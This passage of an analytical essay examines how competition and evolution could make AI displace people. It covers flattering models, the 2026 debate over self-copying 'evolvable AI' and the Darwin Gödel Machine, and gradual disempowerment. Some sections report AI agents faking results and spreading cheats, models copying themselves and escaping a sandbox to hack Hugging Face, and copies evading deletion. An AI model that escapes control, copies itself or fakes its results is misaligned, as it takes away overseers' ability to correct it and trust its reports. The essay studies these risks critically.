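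The clearest case for competition is theoretical. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user can do as well with several badly aligned models as with one perfectly aligned model, if some weighted mixture of the providers' aims comes close to what the user wants. Suppose you care equally about the price and the quality of a laptop. One company's model gives price 80% of the weight and another's gives it 20%. An equal mixture of the two matches your aims, although neither model does on its own.

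But if the two models give price 80% and 60%, no mixture of them gives it as little as 50%. The argument works when providers err in different directions. It applies poorly to flattery, because every company that trains on users' approval is likely to err in the same direction.

GPT-4o's record is mixed. After users complained, OpenAI withdrew HH, a version of the model, within days, faster than most regulators could have acted. In October 2025 the child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Yet some customers wanted the more flattering GPT-4o back. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that a year later Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version for teenagers and found that it failed in five key areas.

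Developers can also refuse to allow some kinds of training. OpenAI's paid service rejected El and Zou's election material when they tried to train a model on it, though they report no comparable limits on training for sales or social media attention. The best evidence that a market can reward accuracy is still Pilgrim and colleagues' simulation, in which agents became much more accurate when wrong answers cost them money. Flattery is harder for a market to eliminate, because customers who notice it may like it.

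### Did any of this make people less necessary?

Most of the traits that spread in these cases have little to do with replacing people. A model with a looser licence or fewer languages needs people as much as before. Automatic documentation saves people a little writing, but the documents also got shorter, so some of that work may no longer be getting done.

If anything, flattery makes a model more dependent on people, as clover depends on bees, because the model is selected for being liked. That could change if AI agents did the shopping, as El and Zou expect they might, because sales models would then compete to appeal to other software.

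It is less clear how cheating affects whether people become redundant. A company whose agents fake their results has a reason to keep staff to check them, but an AI could also do the checking. Vaid's AI reviewer missed only one cheat in 172, although rejecting the cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them.

Step 3 is that those who do without people compete better. The trait that matters for this step is the ability to finish a job without help, and none of these studies was designed to measure whether competition selects for it. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply, which shows that developers are producing this ability quickly. Competition presumably favours it too, because customers pay for finished work. An agent that does a freelancer's project well can take the freelancer's place without flattering, lying or cheating.

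## AI that copies itself: the 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

Companies, customers and hobbyists decided which of the models in the last section spread. An AI system that copied itself and found somewhere to run the copies would take over part of that decision. Selection among the copies could then be blind, as it was in Tierra. In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *Evolvable AI* that AI is moving in this direction. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels works on AI and robotics, and Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist known for his work on the major steps in the history of life. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current research, but they don't say that any exist yet.

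### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In one, the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which variants reproduce. Programmers have used such methods since the 1960s, and The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some recent ones. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt vary the written instructions that language models receive and keep those that work best. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations, and these programs rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

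In an ecosystem scenario, variants compete for whatever they need to keep running, without anyone setting the criteria for selection. Those that last and spread become common whether or not anybody wants them. Müller and colleagues expect this to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, partly because similar competition did so in Tierra.

The two scenarios match what Boudry and Friederich had called domesticated and feral AI, and both sides think the feral kind is much more dangerous. The sides disagree about how close today's AI is to being feral and how long breeders can stay in control.

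### Who sets the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues' main example of research that is edging towards an ecosystem is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding system from 2025. It takes half its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Nobody managed to build one. The new system replaces proof with testing, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), it works in a loop:

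1. The system picks a parent from an archive of coding agents.
2. The parent, which runs on a language model, changes its own code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts two sets of programming tests. One consists of bugs to fix and the other of coding challenges.
4. If the new agent works and offers something new, the system adds it to the archive. Otherwise it throws the agent away.

This easily meets Lewontin's three conditions. An agent that programs better may also be better at changing its own program, so improvements can build on one another.

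But the philosopher Maarten Boudry is right that this is breeding. People chose both sets of tests, as he points out, and success at them largely decides which agents have offspring. People also wrote the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. The agents can't change those rules, although the designers suggest letting them do so in future.

Later systems are slightly less constrained. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents, which can edit how it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants. People are still the breeders in both cases, because they decide what counts as a good result however much a system rewrites its methods. They would lose control if agents could stay in the archive without doing well on the tests, or could copy themselves elsewhere.

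### Harm without great intelligence

Many warnings about AI concern the point at which machines match human intelligence at everything. Müller and colleagues call that threshold arbitrary. They think a more important one may be the point at which evolving AI becomes complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. Tierra's programs never reached that point.

They take their evidence from biology. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it alters the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. When cyanobacteria began to release oxygen, they made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence, especially if large numbers of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

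AI could harm people in the same unintended way by using up what they need. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that because AI and people share resources, a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert some that people need to survive. This might happen quite suddenly. Suppose self-copying programs use a millionth of the world's computing power and double every month. After ten months they use about 0.1%, which people could easily overlook, and after twenty months they use all of it.

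Steady doubling is a generous assumption, since people would probably notice and respond before the end. Rabies is also an imperfect comparison, because the virus evolved its control over mammals through a very long history of selection inside them, which the first self-copying AI would lack. That AI would, however, start with a great deal of knowledge about people from its training.

### Control that selects for escape

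People would presumably try to delete AI that copied itself without permission. Müller and colleagues warn that deleting only some of the copies could leave behind AI that is harder to delete. Similarly, when an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, the survivors tend to be resistant, and their descendants inherit the resistance.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI exist, ten of which are better at hiding. Each month a search deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply tenfold. The ordinary copies fall to a tenth of their number every month, while the number of hiders stays the same. After six months, about one ordinary copy and ten hiders remain, and further searches at the same rate won't reduce the number of hiders.

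The HUN-REN Centre says that any imperfect control will select most strongly for escape. The example suggests that this is a little too pessimistic. If the same search starts when there are only a thousand copies, there is about a 1% chance that any of them is a hider. If none is, the search will probably find every copy in four or five months. Smallpox vaccination never reached everybody, yet it eradicated smallpox. Imperfect control can still succeed if it starts early and works faster than resistance appears. The argument also assumes that the copies differ in ways they pass on to their own copies. If they are all identical, a search that can find one can probably find the rest.

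### Breeding for intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeders might lose control of AI, since developers select for cognitive ability and people control other species largely by having more of it. Farmers could breed for milk yield, fur colour or the size of a corn stalk for thousands of years and still decide which animals and plants reproduced, because these traits don't help an organism escape human control. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the April paper, adds that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

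This worries me­thodical breeders more than the antibiotic comparison should, because it applies while developers still control every copy.

Müller and colleagues also expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms. An animal's genes don't pass on what it has learned, but an AI system could write what it has learned into the next version. Lamarck, whom Butler preferred to Darwin later in life, thought living things evolved in roughly this way. Developers can also merge two models, or move a useful part from one to another, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how a language model could predict what it needs to survive and then find the code for it, instead of relying on a lucky mutation.

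These shortcuts would produce variants faster, but selecting among them would still take time. If it takes a month to see which of a thousand new versions spreads best, designing them in a second saves little time. As with cars, lessons from blind selection also apply less directly when there is more redesign. Rapid redesign might let an AI that served people well produce tame descendants, but it could also let one that already promoted its own spread get better at spreading.

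### Boudry's reply

Boudry replied in July 2026 with a letter to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the April paper. The letter condensed a longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind selection could make AI selfish, but thinks current methods bring us nowhere near that.

Müller and colleagues had objected that nobody controls AI breeding centrally. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may later select for posts that spread, and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the old varieties of crops and dogs, often without thinking about it. They bred dogs in many directions because they wanted different things, and he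 expects similarly varied aims to make a general drift towards selfish AI less likely. A criminal's AI may do harm, but it does what the criminal wants, just as more addictive cigarettes served the tobacco companies that sold them.

Separate breeders can still change models in the same direction, as people on Hugging Face did when their modifications shifted models towards English and looser licences. Variety also offers little protection against a single breeder who selects for the ability to spread without permission. If that breeder succeeds, the resulting line can grow regardless of what the breeder wants or how docile all the other lines are.

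Boudry cites chess programs to counter the argument about intelligence. Programmers have selected them for strength for decades, and they now far outplay the best human players, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that a drive for dominance must come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks all cognitive ability is dangerous. But a chess program can only choose moves. Developers now select AI for skill at writing code and dealing with people, which is much more like being able to open the gate. A reader commenting on Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* mentions an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models need not have wanted power to do this, and evolution had not taught them to, but no chess program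 could have done it.

Boudry thinks AI probably will go feral at some point, through accident or malice, and he agrees that it would then be very hard to stamp out. But he doubts this would be the end of the world. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without a catastrophe or a final winner. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey, though he mentions one exception, our own ancestors, who wiped out several species of large animal. He also argues that feral AI would have to compete with tame AI, which people could use to hunt it down.

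A parasite that exterminates its hosts dies with them, as Tierra's parasites did when they had no host nearby, but a competitor can survive without its rivals. Feral AI that depended on human-run power stations would be like a parasite, which can do enormous harm without exterminating its hosts. Feral AI that could run its own power stations would be a competitor, as our ancestors were, and whether tame AI could stop it would depend on which kind was more capable.

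### The authors' answer

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) start from the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the three researchers want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

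Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He grants that truly catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for a special rule. His objection is weaker against stopping AI from copying itself without permission than against banning AI in general, because it is hard to see what people would lose from the narrower restriction.

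Müller and colleagues also argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare disasters. A model that fails disastrously in one task out of 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 test tasks without such a failure, but would fail about a hundred times in ten million real tasks. Boudry repeats his earlier answer that dog breeders didn't need to understand heredity. But a model's flaws, unlike those of a single dog, are present in every copy.

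The dispute over deception is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI able to deceive people gains leverage over them, which might help it start replicating with variation. Boudry thinks language models only imitate the deceptive people in their training data. A moth with false eyes on its wings isn't conscious of deceiving anyone either, but its genes spread if the trick works. He says a language model's future, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

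That claim is in tension with another of his, that AI companies invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. If a model that is caught leaves no successors, then its future does depend partly on whether it is caught. Undetected deception could then spread without any intent to spread it, like the fakes in Lo and Zhao's model.

The April paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the coronavirus came from viruses with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been under human control. The authors say he misread their point, which was that people already knew how new diseases could jump from animals to humans and could have regulated the activities that make this more likely.

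### Copying once and keeping a lineage going

AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, though Müller and colleagues describe this as "not yet a consequence of evolution". A copy founds a lineage only if it makes further copies, and those do the same. What matters is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before somebody deletes it or it stops working. Call this number R, as epidemiologists do for the spread of a disease. If R is below 1, a single original leads to a limited number of copies on average:

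total, including the original = 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

With an R of 0.5, the total is 2 before the line dies out, and with an R of 0.9 it is 10. With an R of 1.1, the average population grows about 117-fold in fifty generations, although many lines still die out early by chance. One successful copy in a test is weak evidence of R outside the test, where people own the computers and look for intruders.

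Every copy also needs a computer, electricity and repairs, all of which people still supply. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* concludes that computers can't evolve to succeed us unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. It adds that self-improvement doesn't count as replication.

Evolution does not require complete independence. Viruses need other creatures' cells to copy them, and Butler's clover needs bees to reproduce. AI could likewise evolve on computers that people maintain for their own reasons. If a copy earned $60 a day from online work and paid $40 for computing power, it would have $20 a day left towards starting another. The data centre's owners would also have a reason to keep running it, much as Butler's mill owners kept profitable machines.

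Independence matters a great deal, though, to whether AI could replace us. As long as AI needs people to make chips and run power stations, variants that disrupt the supply of chips or power tend to harm themselves, and people can threaten to cut that supply off. The threat would be weaker if the same data centres also ran hospitals and banks. Evolvable AI could therefore satisfy steps 1 and 2 of the argument for displacement (variation in what spreads, and success that nobody directs) long before it passed Cotra's test of surviving without us.

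### Thresholds for evolvability

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who work in medical research in India, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to regulate. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need a repeatable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. They propose checking for five properties, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can illustrate:

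| Property | In the Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes, within its archive |
| Passes changes on to later versions | Yes, in the agents' code |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, agents rewrite their code |
| Faces selection | Yes, through tests that people chose |
| Can act on the outside world | Only as far as its test environment allows |

A system can evidently have most of the items on the list and still be under firm control, so regulators would also have to ask who controls each one. Rana and Singh's proposed rules address this. No AI system would be allowed to obtain cloud computing power by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would sign every variant so they could revoke it later, and would record what it inherited from earlier ones, including instructions, memories and merged models. Before release, they would test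 whether the system still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh want regulators to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is.

They call for measurable thresholds, but their rules are mostly prohibitions without figures. R would be an obvious thing to measure, but measuring it reliably might require releasing the system, and an estimate from a sealed environment could be badly wrong. Records of ancestry also work only if developers keep them honestly.

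The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither claims that AI is already evolving blindly in the wild. Both think that AI that evolved this way would be dangerous and could do harm without being conscious or malicious. Müller and colleagues want AI replication to require human approval, under central control that the HUN-REN Centre calls "absolute and complete". Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he expects somebody to break it eventually.

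### If people and AI became one unit

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might replace or dominate people in a new major transition, one of the rare events in which evolution begins to act on a new kind of thing. *The evolution of AI* casts doubt on whether this has begun, because the trends cited in the April paper also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that a different kind of transition could occur, in which people and AI come to depend on each other so closely that selection acts on them together.

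The cells of animals and plants arose in a similar way, when two kinds of microbe formed a partnership and one became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

An experiment with bacteria shows how selection can act on a partnership before the partners have any tendency to cooperate. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes 60 small communities, each started with equal numbers of two types that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to an even mixture and used two samples from each to start the next 60. After 35 rounds the communities were still mixed. When the experimenters chose 30 at random instead, the green type, which grew faster, took over every community.

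Rainey imagines a society that makes everyone carry an AI device and gives each child a device with programs copied from the parents' devices. Person-AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Selection could favour pairs that worked well together, until neither the person nor the AI managed well alone. He thinks this could begin soon and fears that somebody might manipulate the process.

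It would take a long time, however. If pairs with some useful feature had 5% more children than the rest, their share would take about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, to rise from 1% to half. AI systems change within months. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes a possibly much quicker route through business. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, it could be used to start new companies that resembled the old one. Competition would then select among combinations of business and AI, and people would keep their jobs if they followed the AI's routines.

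In such a union, people as a group would not be redundant in any of the three senses, though any particular person might still be as replaceable as a single cell. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, suggests that people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information. But Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. People would then be essential and well supplied but have little say over anything. Butler predicted much the same in 1863.

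Hochberg doesn't find this necessarily threatening, because in earlier transitions the parts also lost their autonomy, and the result was more complex and stable forms of life. That precedent offers people little reassurance, since they can mind losing their autonomy in a way that microbes could not. They might also go on minding, because a combination could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without yet being a single thinking one, as Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*.

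The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out conditions for such a union but does not predict it. The union would protect people only while they contributed something that the rest of the combination couldn't get more easily elsewhere. If machines could provide their own energy and build their own successors, selection would no longer favour combinations that included people.

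## Firms and governments that no longer need people

AI could make people redundant without copying itself or wanting anything. Companies and governments compete, and those that replace people with obedient software might outlast those that don't. Selection would then act on the institutions, and the machines would be tools that the successful ones use.

### How markets select firms

Economists usually assume that firms try to make as much profit as possible. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that nobody knows enough about the future to do this, and that economists don't need the assumption. Firms that earn more than they spend survive and the rest disappear, whatever their owners intended.

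He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anything about the drivers. If somebody moved the petrol to another road, that road would become the busy one, although no driver had changed course.

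Alchian applies this to jobs. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a survey that he won't change the size of his workforce. Firms that already use little labour relative to their capital will still have lower costs than the others, so more of them will survive, and the average firm will end up with fewer workers relative to its capital. This is step 3 of the argument for displacement, that those who do without people compete better, and it works even if no employer decides to replace anyone. Cheaper AI should have the same effect as higher wages.

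Many economists have taken the article to show that markets make firms behave as if they maximised profit. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists value it as a defence of that principle, while evolutionary economists claim it as part of their own tradition. But Alchian's condition for survival is weaker, because a firm needs only some profit, not the most it could make. Suppose a firm takes in £1 million a year, spends £900,000, and employs a few people it could replace. If automated rivals force it to cut its prices by 5%, it still makes £50,000 and can keep those employees, but if the cut is 11%, it loses money. Step 3 therefore depends on how far rivals force prices down, as well as on who has the lower costs.

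Displacement can also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that use people and AI, in which displacement happens in two ways. In one, firms gradually reduce the human share of their work. In the other, an industry has already split into firms with only people and firms with only machines, and a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human firms at once. Rising wages can be a misleading sign in this model, because better AI at first makes firms larger, which raises the value of the people who coordinate them, but further progress lowers it again.

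Firms can each profit from replacing workers with AI and still all end up worse off, because their workers are also one another's customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this with identical firms. Suppose there are ten, and each can replace a worker paid £50,000 a year with AI that costs £35,000. The worker finds a job at half the pay and spends £20,000 a year less on the ten firms' products. The firm saves £15,000 and loses only £2,000 in sales, because its rivals bear the rest of the loss. So every firm replaces its workers, and each ends up £5,000 worse off per worker replaced. A single firm that supplied the whole market would have kept its workers. The ten firms are in the same position as the two mills that each bought an engine because the other might. The example leaves out spending by the AI's suppliers, which would reduce the loss.

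### Why institutions serve people now

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is their term for humans losing influence in small steps, without any AI seizing power. They think people keep institutions serving human interests deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because institutions can't run without people. In their view, most of us underestimate this second influence because we have never seen it missing.

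Most people influence what the economy produces by earning and spending money. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. If AI did the work, less of that money would go to them. Companies would also let AI make more decisions about investment and suppliers, because those that insisted on human approval would be slower. The expectation of AI could speed this up. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers who then can't find trained people have more reason to buy the AI.

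The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete to spread. Until now they have needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, since a creed that ruined its followers tended to decline with them. If AI systems wrote, passed on and consumed much of the world's culture, an idea could spread even while its human followers did badly. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the data used to train later models, and a model from a different company can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows a pattern of behaviour passing between AI systems through public text. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney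 interesting, and developers now train their products not to behave like that.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A government that wants skilled taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on human soldiers has to avoid orders they would refuse. Automated police and armies would not refuse orders, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

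*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models an elite that shares just enough income to make revolt not worthwhile. Suppose a successful revolt would gain ordinary people 60 units of income, and revolting would cost them 10. If a revolt has an even chance of success, its expected gain is 0.5 × 60 − 10, or 20, so the elite has to share 20. If better policing cuts the chance to one in five, the elite has to share only 2, and at one in ten it can share nothing. The paper cites research finding that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when signs of revolution grew. It also mentions Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party.

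The same model gives a reason for hope. Threats of revolt are temporary, so people don't trust promises that elites make under threat, and elites have to make those promises binding by granting the vote or writing rights into a constitution. These institutions may outlast the threat that produced them. We can't infer from nineteenth-century Europe whether they would survive if that threat disappeared permanently, because rulers there always had to reckon with the next revolt.

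Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct a failing economy shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government for their living just as it stops depending on them for revenue. If it protects people from manipulative AI by regulating what they can read and watch, it gains power over what voters believe. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

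### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already told a story of this kind in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers, and the software soon does most of the managers' work.
2. Companies that keep making decisions by hand fall behind.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls them the production web.
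4. They replace their remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages, and sell people a wealth of cheap goods.
5. Regulators and company boards lose track of what the companies are doing. Nobody can prove harm in court while goods are so cheap.
6. People realise that the companies' aims are not theirs, but by now they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

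Critch tells the story of the production web three times. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the third, banks and governments try harder to keep up, but countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce drives them. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Likewise, fixing one company or one AI system would not stop the production web.

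The first three stages need only the kind of competition that Alchian described. The last is much harder to explain. The companies' shareholders need oxygen, so if the software does what they want, they could tell it to stop. The story therefore works only if the software drifts away from its owners' wishes. That could happen if each board, afraid of being slower than its rivals, checked the software's decisions less and less often, though every board might wish that all the others would slow down. But if software keeps its owners content from month to month while leading them towards suffocation, many AI researchers would call that an ordinary failure to make AI do what its users want.

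### How hard institutions compete

The story also assumes that caring for people is a serious handicap, which some arithmetic suggests it need not be. Suppose one group of companies reinvests all its profits, while another pays 5% to people and reinvests the rest. By the time the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,300-fold. The second group's share of the total has slipped, but the people who live on its payments are far richer than they were. Waiting for human decisions could slow a company much more. If it halved a company's growth rate, that company would have grown only 100-fold in the same time. Competition of this kind would therefore put much more pressure on companies to stop relying on human decisions than to stop paying people.

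Competition between states resembles natural selection less than competition between firms does. There are only about two hundred states, they don't have offspring, and very few have been conquered outright since 1945. A badly run country can last for generations. But governments copy one another's weapons and methods, so a practice can spread without any state collapsing. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by MacInnes and others, who argue that competition between states has at times forced them to adopt whatever is effective, even when it makes their people worse off. This argument applies more to armies than to schools or courts, because a country can keep human judges for a long time without being invaded.

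Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects people to react to what they believe is coming, as depositors empty a bank because they have heard it will fail. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions years before machines can replace them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

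This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as certain, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Fear can also speed up automation, since a government that expects its rival to automate its army may hurry to automate its own. Strikes lose much of their power once employers no longer need workers, so resistance would have to come early, when the harm is still mostly a forecast.

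### Oil states and Norway

Some governments already get much of their money without needing many of their citizens. Political scientists call a government a rentier state if it lives on outside income, such as oil revenue, rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence that governments listen less to their people when they don't need their money.

The research on oil partly supports them. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for representation, and that oil also pays for soldiers and police. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. When they followed individual countries over long periods, some since the nineteenth century,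 they found no sign that relying more on oil made a country more dictatorial. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took control of their oil in the 1970s. They found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after the takeovers.

The narrower claim that oil money helps dictatorships last looks safer. The evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships is much weaker, and Norway is the usual counterexample. Norway adopted parliamentary government in 1884 and had given all adults the vote by 1913, long before companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The state takes most of the profit, saves it in a fund, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries, and its people are among the best served by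 their government.

Norway suggests that institutions built before oil money arrives can survive it. But Norway's government has always relied on its people. Most adults there have jobs and pay high taxes, and conscripts serve in the army. In a country where AI did nearly all the work, the government would no longer rely on its people in these ways. No oil state has been in that position, since even the most repressive still needs human guards.

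The Gulf monarchies bear on a different part of the argument, step 4, that people whom nobody needs lose income, power or resources. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have almost no political power. The economy could mostly do without the labour of the citizens, a small minority, but the state gives them secure jobs and generous benefits. Whether step 4 holds therefore depends on whether the unneeded people belong to the group that the rulers have decided to look after.

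### Owners, voters and their AI advisers

The most detailed published criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that human wages might vanish, but he argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax it. He adds that people would still choose what to read and watch. If AI exploited some of them, others would see them doing badly and copy people who were flourishing instead.

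Davidson finds it hardest to see how the people at the very top would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI. If their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what their users wanted and told them the truth, the systems would warn these leaders when the leaders were about to lose control. The leaders would be few enough to strike a deal, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

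Ownership would give most people little protection. Davidson agrees that it could end up in very few hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly concludes that, without redistribution, most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and nobody else could easily catch up through hard work. Some people would therefore keep their influence through ownership, but the rest would have to rely on the vote.

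The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, run by AI and owned by people, and considers the worry that such companies would speed up disempowerment. It argues that someone must receive the profits from automation, that governments can pass some of them on to people who lose their jobs, and that the other remedies are political. Yet Kulveit and colleagues expect people's political influence to weaken too. Shares have value only as long as courts and police enforce the owners' rights. If that enforcement fails, people who live entirely on dividends can't fall back on wages, as a worker who loses her savings can.

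David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares future owners to kings in an interview with Robert Wiblin. A king may own everything on paper and decide almost nothing. People might likewise own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's without producing anything in it or deciding what it does, and Duvenaud doubts that their property would then be secure. The comparison shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power behind it, but it fits gradual change less well, because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. Their opponents were also people with armies and interests of their own, which obedient software would not have. Duvenaud also says that property rights might last, partly because keeping people alive would be very cheap.

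*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that giving everyone an AI adviser loyal to them alone would not solve the problem, because companies and states also have goals and would have their own AI. If every side gets better advice, the side that was already winning may keep winning. Loyal advisers could also fail to get everyone to cooperate. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors says the question is whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets cleverer together, and is unsure of the answer. Cleverer diplomats might end an arms race, or they might find new ways to make threats that nobody can withdraw.

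Neither side has much evidence on this last question, since nobody has seen states negotiate through AI that they fully trust. Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the case for disempowerment is perhaps more worrying than the diplomatic scenario. In it, AI is only slightly misaligned, hundreds of companies sell it, and many customers prefer products that play down the long-term danger. People who want the truth can still buy honest products, but they start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking part of the economy. This is easier to imagine because some customers preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

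### People who act on the machine's behalf

According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable AI would protect itself and gather resources whatever its goal. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, points out that today's language models work on whatever their users bring them and have no lasting goal of their own that would lead them to protect themselves or gather resources. But the companies that run the models already do this for them by guarding them against theft and tampering, raising money for more computing power, and continually improving them. Estep argues that people will gradually hand these activities over to the AI, and control along with them.

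He compares this to a car whose driver gradually lets the autopilot take over until the steering wheel no longer works. His main evidence comes from Anthropic. Before February 2025, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its software. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%, and engineers mostly directed and reviewed its work.

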